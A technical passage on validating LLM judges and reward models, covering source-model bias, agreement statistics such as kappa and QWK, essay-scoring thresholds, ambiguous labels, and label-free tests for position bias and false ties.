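The source of the answers can affect a grader's verdicts even when the task stays the same. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, found that reward models systematically overrate the answers of certain language models. As a standard they used Chatbot Arena's Elo scores, ratings calculated from people's votes with a system that comes from chess. The difference between two scores gives the expected share of votes:

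P(O) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400))

Here O is the model that the grader may overrate and R is a reference model. If O has 70 points fewer than R, people should prefer O's answers about 40% of the time, so P(O) is 0.40. Zhu and colleagues had each reward model score both models' answers to the same prompts, converted the score differences into win probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, and averaged them. The "Mismatch Degree" is the gap between this average and P(O), divided by P(O) or 1 − P(O), whichever is larger. If the average for O is 78%, the Mismatch Degree is 0.38/0.60, or about 0.63.

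Zhu and colleagues calculated this for five reward models, with a version of Google's Gemma 2 as O and GPT-4o mini as R. The values ranged from 0.16 to 0.64, so the choice of grader made a large difference. The overrated language models had all been trained on preferences, often with labels from other language models, and Zhu and colleagues suspect this is the cause. If they are right, a company that trains its chatbot this way and then compares it with a competitor's could see an improvement that its customers would not notice.

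The Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect standard because they average over whatever visitors ask, while Zhu and colleagues used 805 AlpacaEval prompts to show the bias and a general collection of preference data to correct it. Some of the mismatch could come from this difference in prompts. But Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval rank models almost identically, and different prompts would not easily explain why the five reward models' results differed so much for the same pair of language models.

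To correct the bias, Zhu and colleagues shifted O's scores until its average win rate matched the one from Chatbot Arena. They then used the shifted scores to relabel the pairs of answers, and trained the reward model further on the new labels. An older Skywork reward model improved from 68.7% to 73.9% on the chat part of RM-Bench, but only from 62.0% to 62.4% on maths. Further training on the original labels had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the relabelling. A maker who applies such a correction should retest every domain, since it can help in one and do little in the others.

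### Expert judgement: TASTE

Graders do worse still on some questions that require expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

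The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would agree on 77%, based on the scores of researchers who took no part in the labeller's discussion. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models of the time on general agent tests. General ability is therefore weak evidence that a model can grade in a specialised domain.

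With 92 pairs, someone who tosses a coin will usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if 19 people tossed coins, the best of them would on average score about 60%. Fable 5's result, taken alone, could therefore be luck. But Baig and colleagues also found that the model's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as they let it reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time, which is some evidence against luck. The gap between Fable 5 and the experts is less likely to be due to chance than its lead over guessing.

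Opus 5 came out after Fable 5, but its score was within the range of guessing, so a user cannot assume that switching to a newer model will improve judging in every domain. Even the lowest score that Baig and colleagues report, about 41%, doesn't show that the model prefers worse proposals, because with so few pairs a score would have to fall below about 40% to be distinguishable from guessing.

TASTE itself covers more than one domain. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, the model scored only about 23% on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question, even when the rubric tells them not to. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points. The sample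 is tiny, but a laboratory would probably use such a grader this way, asking one question, collecting several proposals and having the grader choose.

The 77% for humans also applies to a selected set of cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Most pairs of proposals that a laboratory wants to compare will not have a confident expert and a two-point gap, so both people and models may do worse on ordinary pairs than the headline figures. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had no web search. More time and better tools might raise both scores. A domain statement for such a grader should include the fact that the published figures describe quick judgements.

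### Cases outside the tested domain

Users can start checking whether a grader's test results apply to their own cases by comparing those cases with the test set on each property listed in the domain statement. Differences in language, length or source model are easy to measure. If the longest answer in the test had 364 tokens and a user's answers typically have 2,000, the test provides little evidence of how well the grader will judge them.

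To find less obvious differences, a user needs the test cases. They can mix these with an equal number of their own and train a simple classifier to tell which set each case came from. If the classifier is right about half the time on fresh cases, it has found no difference, but if it is right 95% of the time, the sets differ and the user should find out how. A difference in punctuation may be harmless, but a difference in subject probably isn't. The maker has to publish the cases for this to work, and published cases can end up in the training data of later graders. A maker could compromise by publishing only a sample.

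The most direct way to check the grader's accuracy is to label some of one's own cases, since neither comparison measures it. Suppose the tutoring company has its teachers judge 100 randomly chosen pairs, and the grader agrees with them on 62. The true rate of agreement then probably lies between 52% and 72%, well below the advertised 86.5%. Fifty pairs would be enough to detect a gap this large. The company would need to repeat the check if its product or students change, or if it trains a model against the grader, because training changes the model's answers.

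No maker can test every domain in advance. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes a mathematics benchmark and another, RMB, that covers 49 real-world scenarios. Adding more tasks solves only part of the problem. Six types of task, ten languages, three lengths, three levels of difficulty and 20 source models make 10,800 combinations. Testing each with 100 cases would take more than a million labelled cases, and every new language model would add 540 combinations.

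The characteristic that matters may also be one that nobody thought to list. Han and colleagues chose their 60 cases by speaker, length and completeness. The judge's average scores for the five language models broadly followed the human ratings, but its scores for individual remarks often did not, particularly when the speaker was not being literal. The researchers found this pattern by studying the remarks on which the judge and the raters differed most. Makers can do the same with their own test results and add what they learn to the domain statement. Users can help extend the statement by reporting failures on cases that the maker never saw.

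## Agreement with human labels

Graders are usually evaluated by how often their verdicts match people's. This agreement rate depends on the people as well as the grader. If the tutoring company's teachers had judged their 100 pairs carelessly, even a perfect grader would have disagreed with them on many. Documentation that reports agreement should therefore describe the reference labels (the human judgements used as the standard), including who gave them, what instructions those people followed, how many of them judged each item, and how often they agreed with one another.

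### Describing the reference labels

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy et al., 2026) describes its raters in unusual detail. The benchmark, from Oxford University Press and the Oxford Internet Institute, tests how well language models can plan lessons, give feedback and do other work involved in teaching English as a second language. Of the 367 people invited, 241 took part, and the team excluded 20 for signs of cheating or careless work, such as spending less than a minute on a typical item. The remaining 221 came from 45 countries, and most had long experience in education. More than half lived in five European countries and only four lived in Brazil, so a Brazilian school can see that the labels mostly reflect classrooms in other countries.

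The instructions given to the grader and the human raters matter because the two may be judging different things. Han and colleagues had three trained raters score each interpretation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence, using a rubric that the study prints in full. The judge used Amazon's ready-made criteria, such as "faithfulness" and "correctness". Its scores differed substantially in size from the human scores, and some of that gap may come from the different criteria. Readers can consider this explanation only because the study includes both sets of criteria.

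The number of raters per item affects how much the labels depend on one person's habits and mistakes. Let r be the reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. The reliability of the average of k raters is then:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Documentation should state whether a reliability figure describes one rater or the average of several, because averaging raises reliability. If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, the average of three such raters has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of twelve has 0.89. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items. Their averaged scores were highly reliable, but each student's own scores may not have been.

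### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance. If people label 90 of 100 answers good, a grader that passes all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time but never catches a bad answer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. For pass-or-fail verdicts, p_e is the chance that both pass an answer plus the chance that both fail it. People pass 90% of the answers and the grader passes 100%, so p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement below the chance level gives a negative kappa.

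Suppose another grader passes 85 of the 90 good answers and fails 5 of the 10 bad ones. It also agrees with people 90% of the time, but p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.44.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the proportion of good answers. A grader that is right about 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are good, but only 0.59 if nine in ten are. A maker can avoid this problem by publishing how many good answers and how many bad answers the grader passed and failed. Users can calculate raw agreement and kappa from these four counts, as well as sensitivity (the share of good answers that the grader passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers that it fails).

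Scores on a scale need a different measure, since giving an essay 3 instead of 4 is a smaller error than giving it 0. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

For example, suppose people and two graders all use each score from 0 to 4 equally often, and both graders match the human score on 70% of essays. On the rest, the first grader is off by one point and the second by three. Ordinary kappa is about 0.63 for both. The squared difference expected by chance is 4, so QWK is about 0.93 (1 − 0.3/4) for the first grader and 0.33 (1 − 2.7/4) for the second.

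### Thresholds from essay scoring

Testing companies had to decide when to trust automated essay scores long before LLM judges existed. Many follow a framework for high-stakes tests that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. Its numerical thresholds appear in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a 2023 study from the testing organization ETS by Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues.

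| Measure | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between automated and human scores | At least 0.70 | About half the variation in scores (0.70² = 0.49) then comes from the scoring model and not from error |
| Drop in QWK compared with two human raters | Less than 0.10 | The program should agree with people almost as well as they agree with each other |
| Difference between average automated and human scores, in standard deviations | Less than 0.15 | The program should not be much harsher or more lenient than people |

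A program has to pass all three tests. If two human raters reach a QWK of 0.85 with each other and the program reaches 0.72 with a human, the program passes the first test but fails the second because its agreement is 0.13 lower. The framework also requires evidence beyond agreement, including how the scores relate to independent measures of ability and how automated scoring affects different groups of test takers.

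The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from three US professional associations, calls on test developers to document the basis for a scoring algorithm but sets no minimum level of agreement.

Later work largely keeps the thresholds. Casabianca and colleagues wrote in 2023 that large-scale testing still relied heavily on the framework, and the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's school tests, includes exact agreement and QWK among its metrics. But researchers have pointed out problems with fixed thresholds. One is that a program's agreement with a human rater also depends on how consistent human raters are. ETS researchers correct for this by estimating the correlation with the "true score", the average that an essay would get from a very large number of raters:

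correlation with the true score = (correlation with one rater) / √(correlation between two raters)

If a program's scores correlate at 0.70 with one rater's, and two raters' scores correlate at 0.50 with each other, the program's correlation corrected for rater noise is 0.99. The program is then nearly perfect, and the human scores are noisy. If the two raters correlate at 0.90 instead, a program with the same 0.70 correlation has a corrected correlation of only 0.74. Both programs meet a threshold of 0.70 on the uncorrected correlation.

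Casabianca and colleagues examined a related measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which is the share of the variation in true scores that the automated scores predict. PRMSE can be low even when the usual measures are high. For one test item it was 0.25, although QWK was 0.86. Calculating PRMSE requires two human scores for at least some answers, and it has no accepted threshold.

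The ETS team examined what a given level of agreement means in practice by adding increasing amounts of noise to the automated scores for one writing item on an English test. They then compared the resulting proficiency levels of 11,532 test takers with the levels they would have received if humans had scored the item.

| QWK on the item | Same level, full test | Same level, test half as long |
|---|---|---|
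| 0.90 (no added noise) | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.74 | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| 0.67 | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| 0.62 | 97.3% | 90.5% |

There is no abrupt change at 0.70. The same loss of agreement did more damage on the short test, where the item made up 8.7% of the available points, than on the longer one, where it made up 4.7%. The study covers only one item, but it suggests that the threshold should depend on how much a decision relies on the score. An LLM judge that alone decides whether a student passes would need to agree with people more closely than one that supplies a small part of the mark.

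Another approach is to compare the grader with the people it would replace. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, used 631 German answers from economics and medical education, which two to five people had scored on a total of 103 criteria. For 91 of the criteria, replacing one person with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement within the group. This standard adjusts to the difficulty of the task, but it is easy to meet when the human raters barely agree. The team also tried 523 configurations, so some of the best results may be due to luck. Baumartz and colleagues conclude that LLMs can reduce human raters' workload, but that people still need to validate the scores.

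### Items with more than one reasonable label

All these measures treat disagreement between people as error, but people can also disagree because more than one label is reasonable. A comment may be toxic in one culture and harmless in another, or the instructions may not specify whether sarcasm counts as toxic. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when developers validate a judge on items like these.

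Developers usually make each rater choose one label and then take the majority. Guerdan and colleagues call the first step "forced choice" and contrast it with asking for a "response set", in which the rater selects every label they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the share of people who choose "yes" under forced choice is:

share who choose "yes" = (share who find only "yes" reasonable) + f × (share who find both reasonable)

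Here f is the probability that someone who finds both answers reasonable chooses "yes". If half the raters choose "yes", the raters may be divided into two camps that firmly disagree, or all of them may accept both answers and choose at random. The forced labels are the same in both cases, so nobody can use them to tell the cases apart.

This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose a company wants to filter 100 comments, of which 40 are clearly toxic, 30 are clearly harmless and 30 are ambiguous, meaning that everyone finds both labels reasonable. When forced to choose, people label the ambiguous comments "not toxic". Judge A understands every comment correctly, but labels the ambiguous ones "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge B misses 10 of the clearly toxic comments and considers all the ambiguous ones harmless. Under forced choice, A agrees with people on 70 comments and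 B on 90, so the company chooses B.

But suppose the company wants to block all 70 comments that people could reasonably consider toxic. A would identify all of them if it could select both labels, while B would block only 30. If the company instead wants to block only the 40 clearly toxic comments, A's response sets still identify all of them, and B again finds only 30. The validation penalized A for resolving ambiguity differently from people, which is unrelated to how well it can identify toxic comments.

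The usual validation methods can also fail to select the best judge on real data. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments in the first version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. The judge selected by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable labels. In the final version, which covers nine models and 11 rating tasks, judges selected by the usual methods performed up to 31% worse.

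Response sets can still contain ordinary mistakes, since a tired rater can overlook a reasonable label. Guerdan and colleagues model such errors separately, but assume for simplicity that all raters make them at the same rate. For a yes-or-no question, a simpler method is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Documentation should state which method the maker used and, if possible, include each rater's labels, because majority labels alone don't show which items raters disagreed on.

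### L2-Bench's kappa of 0.746

L2-Bench uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge. The judge receives an answer, an expert's reference answer and a criterion, such as whether a lesson plan has realistic timings, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. Edgell and colleagues report that the judge had a kappa of 0.746 against the majority vote of their practitioners on 326 criteria. This is above their target of 0.60 and within the range commonly described as "substantial" agreement (0.61 to 0.80).

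The appendix attributes 0.746 to a different judge, DeepSeek V3.2, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a kappa of 0.719. The main text may define a majority differently, but readers can't tell. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. With 326 criteria, a measured kappa of 0.719 is compatible with a true value from about 0.63 to 0.81, and the range is probably wider because many criteria concern the same answer. But anyone repeating the validation needs to know which model produced which figure.

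The practitioners agreed with each other on 89.8% of verdicts, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.362. Alpha corrects for chance much as kappa does and also works when items have different numbers of raters. Edgell and colleagues warn against comparing this figure directly with the judge's 0.746, because a majority vote removes some of the noise in individual verdicts. The gap therefore doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than the experts. A fairer test would compare both the judge and a single practitioner with the majority of the other practitioners. Even the majority could be unreliable, because only 60% of the items in the study reached the target of three raters.

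Kappa also does not show which kinds of mistakes the judge makes. The appendix lists an accuracy of 90.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. People passed 93.5% of the criteria that the judge passed (its precision), and the judge passed 93.8% of the criteria that people passed (its recall). These figures imply that people passed about 77% of the criteria and that the judge's specificity was about 78%, so it passed more than one in five of the criteria that people failed.

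This calculation assumes that recall refers to passes. Edgell and colleagues describe recall as a measure of catching poor answers, but then human graders would have marked 77% of the criteria as failed, which is implausible when even the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 78.8% on the benchmark. The team's stated priority is to avoid passing poor material that could reach learners, so specificity matters most here, but the paper does not report it.

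The validation also covers only answers written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the judge was grading its own work. The benchmark ranks nine other models, the weakest of which, Magistral Small, scored 50.7%. A weaker model produces more failures for the judge to miss, so the judge's leniency probably raises its score more.

The reference answers may also be flawed. Practitioners found that these supposedly ideal answers met only 80.9% of the criteria. In a blind comparison, they preferred the reference answer to Claude Sonnet 4.6's just 51.3% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judge may still benefit from seeing a reference answer, but users should not assume that it is better than the answer being graded.

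The kappa is good evidence that the judge applies the criteria to Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers roughly as most practitioners would. It is much weaker evidence for small differences in the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT 5.4 by 1.4 percentage points, and Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors or disagreement over the criteria could explain a gap of that size.

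## Tests of a judge that need no human labels

A developer can find some of a judge's faults without human labels by building pairs of answers whose correct verdict is known from how the pair was made. For example, if the two answers are identical, the correct verdict is a tie, and a judge that picks one has made a mistake.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, turned this idea into a protocol called the Judge Datasheet. The title refers to the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and an October revision added much new data and withdrew one conclusion.

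### The four steps of the protocol

The first step uses pairs with nothing to choose between them: two empty answers, two answers containing only blank space, or two identical texts. The judge may choose either answer or declare a tie. Its dark current is the rate of false preferences on these pairs:

dark current = (verdicts that pick an answer) / (all verdicts on empty or identical pairs)

The second step uses pairs of equal quality. Each of the ten tasks in the test has five required elements, and both answers in a pair contain the same elements in different words. The judge sees each pair twice, with the answers in both orders. If the answers are X and Y, the main outcomes are:

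| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y | The preference follows position (first place) |
| Y | X | The preference follows position (second place) |
| X | X | The preference follows content |
| X | Tie | The judge has a preference in one order only |
| Tie | Tie | Correct |

Two rates summarize the consistent mistakes:

position-following rate = (pairs in which the judge picks the same place twice) / (all pairs)

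content-following rate = (pairs in which the judge picks the same answer twice) / (all pairs)

The third step checks whether the judge notices real differences, since a judge that always declared a tie would pass the first two steps perfectly. For each task, Usami and colleagues wrote a ladder of answers containing none, one, two and so on up to all five of the required elements. Each answer includes everything in the one below it and one more element, so the higher answer is better by construction. For a gap of d elements:

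detection rate = (verdicts that pick the answer with d more elements) / (all verdicts on pairs with that gap)

Usami and colleagues call this "target sensitivity". It is not the statistical sensitivity defined earlier, which is the share of acceptable answers that a grader passes.

The answers in each pair are close in length, so a judge cannot succeed just by choosing the longer one. But at the largest gap, the better answer is four words shorter in all ten tasks, so a judge that favors shorter answers would have a slight advantage.

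The fourth step repeats some of the comparisons with a stricter instruction about when to declare a tie.

### Results for three judges

The June version tested the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Llama, the smallest, had a dark current of 67%, and in 97% of the pairs where both answers were equally good, its preference depended on which answer came first.

The 67% is harder to interpret. Each model gave 120 verdicts, 40 each for empty, blank and identical answers, and 67% of 120 is about 80. Llama could have reached this figure by picking a side in every empty or blank case and declaring a tie in every identical one. The empty and blank cases also used one prompt each, repeated 40 times, so they are much weaker evidence than 80 different pairs. The October version therefore treats them separately from identical texts. Someone choosing a judge should want both figures,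 because a system that sometimes crashes and returns an empty answer needs a judge that can handle empty answers.

The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, did better. It expressed a false preference in 25.8% of its verdicts on equal-quality pairs. To see where these came from, one can add up the outcomes:

false preference rate = (position-following rate) + (content-following rate) + (share of pairs with a preference in one order only) / 2

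The last term is halved because only one of the two verdicts on such a pair is wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B, the first two terms are 0 and 0.083 in some order, and the share with a one-order preference is 0.35:

0 + 0.083 + 0.35/2 = 0.258

Of the 60 pairs, the model therefore picked a side in both orders for 5 and in only one order for 21, so most of its false preferences disappeared when the answers changed places. A user could remove these by running every comparison in both orders and accepting a preference only if the two verdicts agree. The same rule would turn Llama's position-following verdicts into ties, but would not remove preferences that follow content.

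### A stricter instruction about ties

Usami and colleagues also tried to remove Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences with a stricter prompt. The model then expressed no preference on any of the equal-quality pairs. But its detection rate for the smallest real difference, a single required element, fell from 94% to 50%, and every correct verdict it lost became a tie.

Whether the stricter instruction is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose half of a user's pairs are equal in quality and half differ by one element. In 100 comparisons, the stricter instruction prevents about 13 false preferences and adds 22 unnecessary ties. It is worth using only if a false preference is at least 1.7 times as harmful as an unnecessary tie. A company choosing the final version of a product might accept the extra ties, but one looking for small improvements between versions probably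 wouldn't.

The stricter instruction tells the judge to choose an answer only if it has a material advantage, and to declare a tie if the evidence is insufficient. The first version of the paper concluded that this instruction had only made the judge more cautious, without reducing its ability to tell answers apart. The October version withdraws this claim and includes a larger test on 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, in which the judge compares a preferred answer with a rejected one in both orders. This test relies on the benchmark's existing labels.

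| Judge | Instruction | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Ordinary | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 | Ordinary | 185 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 183 | 2 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Ordinary | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 177 | 15 | 12 |

Each row has 204 verdicts, including one invalid response from Qwen2.5-32B. For that model, the stricter instruction prevented 19 wrong choices but also 48 correct ones. Qwen3.6-35B made five more wrong choices than before, which extra caution alone would not explain. The other two judges hardly changed, so the effect of a tie instruction on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

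Neither Qwen2.5-32B nor Qwen3.6-35B expressed a preference on any of the 102 identical pairs, under either instruction. Someone who tested only identical pairs would have thought the two instructions equally good.

A judge that makes no mistakes in a test can still have an error rate above zero. If it makes none on n independent pairs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 2.9% for 102 pairs. Getting this limit below 5% takes at least 59 pairs without a mistake. With the ordinary instruction, gpt-oss-120b picked a side on two of the 102 identical pairs, which gives an upper limit of 6.0%, so it missed the 5% standard that Usami and colleagues had set.

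In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found a similar trade-off in commercial models. They showed judges pairs of answers with the same content, but one answer in each pair also had source labels and other citation-like formatting. When asked only to choose the better answer, GPT-5.5 chose the one with this formatting 85.8% of the time on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. A strict instruction to ignore the formatting reduced that rate to zero.

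Zhao and colleagues then used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a step in the supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the more complete answer in 91 of the pairs. With the plain prompt, all three commercial judges chose it at least 99.5% of the time. A stricter prompt told them to ignore formatting but still use the completeness of the support to decide between equally correct answers. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more complete answer only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%, and the rest were ties. GPT-5.5 still chose it 99% of the time.

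An even stricter prompt reduced all three to 15% or less, but this result is weaker evidence of a fault because the judges were following the prompt's instruction to declare a tie even if the supporting detail differed.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this loss by having each judge first convert both answers into standard records of claims, evidence and missing steps, without the citation formatting, and then compare the records. All three judges chose the better answer at least 97% of the time. This method costs five to six times as much as a single call, and the first step may involve some grading because the judge has to identify what is missing.

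### Position bias in current judges

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues found it in 2023 by having GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice and asking judges to compare the two answers. Most judges favored the answer shown first. The same judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so comparing identical answers was already too easy a test to reveal the bias.

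Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and calculated how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The results ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Yet Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability when it judged the same pairs again. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time, so a badly biased judge can look reliable if its maker reports only repeatability.

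Net position bias can also hide mistakes. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of equally good responses, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks whichever response comes first both times on 20 pairs, picks whichever comes second both times on another 20, and declares ties on the rest. Its net position bias is zero because the two tendencies cancel out, but its preference followed position in 40% of the pairs. Documentation should give both figures.

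A judge's position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench in the test by Norman and colleagues. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found 908 cases in which its verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them, it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one, it chose whichever came first both times. These counts exclude consistent verdicts, so they show the direction of the bias but not how common it was. Still, a user who grades summaries would want to know about this bias and would have little reason to expect it from the MT-Bench figure.

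Judges seem to be less consistent when the two answers are close in quality. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers containing advertising. Swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for the best judge. By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that LLM judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts after a swap. Its pairs came from datasets with a preferred and a rejected answer, so many of the differences were probably easier to see. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) also describes evidence that position bias varies with the difference in quality between the answers.

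Some of the inconsistency may just be randomness, because a judge can change its verdict even when it receives exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues correct for this by sending each original prompt twice:

excess = (share of verdicts that change after the swap) − (share that change on a plain repeat)

If a judge changes 31% of its verdicts when the answers are swapped and 10% when the same prompt is repeated, the swap rate exceeds the repeat rate by 21 percentage points. The swap test in *LLMAdBench* does not subtract a repeat rate, so its 31% may include random variation as well as position bias.

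Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. These models are far cheaper than LLM judges, but anyone who switches to one to save money should repeat the position test.

Position tests also depend on whether the judge may declare a tie. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models pairs of résumés that differed only in a section on activities and interests. When the models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the first résumé. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. The models also appeared to discriminate severely by ethnicity when forced to choose, but this effect vanished when ties were allowed. A dark current figure is therefore meaningless for a judge that has to choose,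 although one can still test whether it favors one position.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) found that the scoring format largely determines how often a judge declares ties, almost regardless of which model is judging. It recommends publishing the exact format, the probability of a tie, the position bias, how the test balanced positions, and the share of verdicts that the software could read. In one of the October tests by Usami and colleagues, the software could not read 211 of the 612 verdicts from a model called Devstral Small 2 because the model wrapped them in formatting that the checker did not accept, so the team reported no reliability figures for that model.

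### What agreement figures hide

Two judges can have the same rate of agreement with people even if they behave very differently on equally good answers, because a common way to calculate agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie. Suppose people prefer one answer in 800 of a test's 1,000 pairs and call the other 200 ties. Two judges each match people on 85% of the 800. On the other 200, one judge always declares a tie, while the other always picks the answer listed first. Both have a published agreement rate of 85%.

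Suppose a company uses these judges to compare its model with an equally good competitor and always puts its own answers first. If a tie counts as half a win and the judges' errors on the 800 pairs balance out, the first judge gives the company 50% of the wins. The second gives it 60%, because it counts all 200 equal pairs as wins for the company, in addition to the 400 it wins among the other pairs. A swap test would reveal this difference between the judges without human labels.

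Real judges can have a position bias that their rates of agreement with people don't reveal. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three judges each agreed with people about 70% of the time. People chose the second answer in almost exactly half of the pairs, since the order was random, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges, chose it more than 60% of the time.

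### How far to trust tests without labels

The June results come from ten synthetic tasks and three open models, and the researchers tried the stricter instruction on only one of them. They did not compare the judges with people. The figures show how the protocol works, but not how common these faults are in judges that developers use today.

The protocol also assumes that a judge should be perfect on equal pairs, though people are not perfect either. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% between well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, rising to only 21.1% for closely matched models. Voters may have noticed real differences between individual answers, so these rates don't show how often people prefer one of two equally good answers. Measuring that would require giving people the protocol's equal-quality pairs.

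It is harder to establish that two answers are equally good. If both contain the same required elements but one is clearer, a judge that prefers the clearer one in both orders may be right. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons alone can never separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for certain presentation, because both would produce the same verdicts. Position-following verdicts don't have this problem, since moving an answer doesn't change its quality. A high position-following rate is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than a high content-following rate.

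In October, Usami and colleagues left out 51 pairs of supposedly equivalent answers because nobody had confirmed the equivalence. Instead, they built 96 programming tasks with few enough possible inputs for a computer to check every one. Each task had a correct program, a second correct program written differently, and a faulty one. All three judges, Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, declared a tie on every pair of correct programs, whichever program came first. Qwen3.8 also picked the correct program over the faulty one at least 95% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b did so every time.

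The programs were simple, and the results may not carry over to other prompts. In a smaller test, Usami and colleagues showed the judges a third program they were not allowed to choose. With the ordinary instruction, Qwen3.8's rate of correct ties fell from 100% to 86%, although it became better at spotting faulty programs. Users should therefore run the tests with the prompt they intend to use. The tests can be quick. In the RewardBench 2 study, Qwen2.5-32B completed all 612 comparisons in under five minutes.

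Tests without labels can also cover more than pairwise comparisons. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) used an AI agent to write tests for a particular judge based on its instructions. One test for a toxicity judge added a belittling remark without swear words to a neutral text. The score should not fall by more than a small allowance for random variation. No fixed set of tests suits every judge, because the same change can affect criteria differently. For example, adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage.

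Ludwick and Hsiao then checked whether their tests predicted performance on human labels. They ranked 11 judges by their results on the tests for faithfulness (whether a summary stays true to its source) and compared this ranking with one from a human-labelled benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.852, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With a fixed library of tests, the correlation was only 0.100. The exact figures are uncertain with 11 judges and one criterion, but the contrast suggests that these tests are most informative when they match what the judge is supposed to measure.

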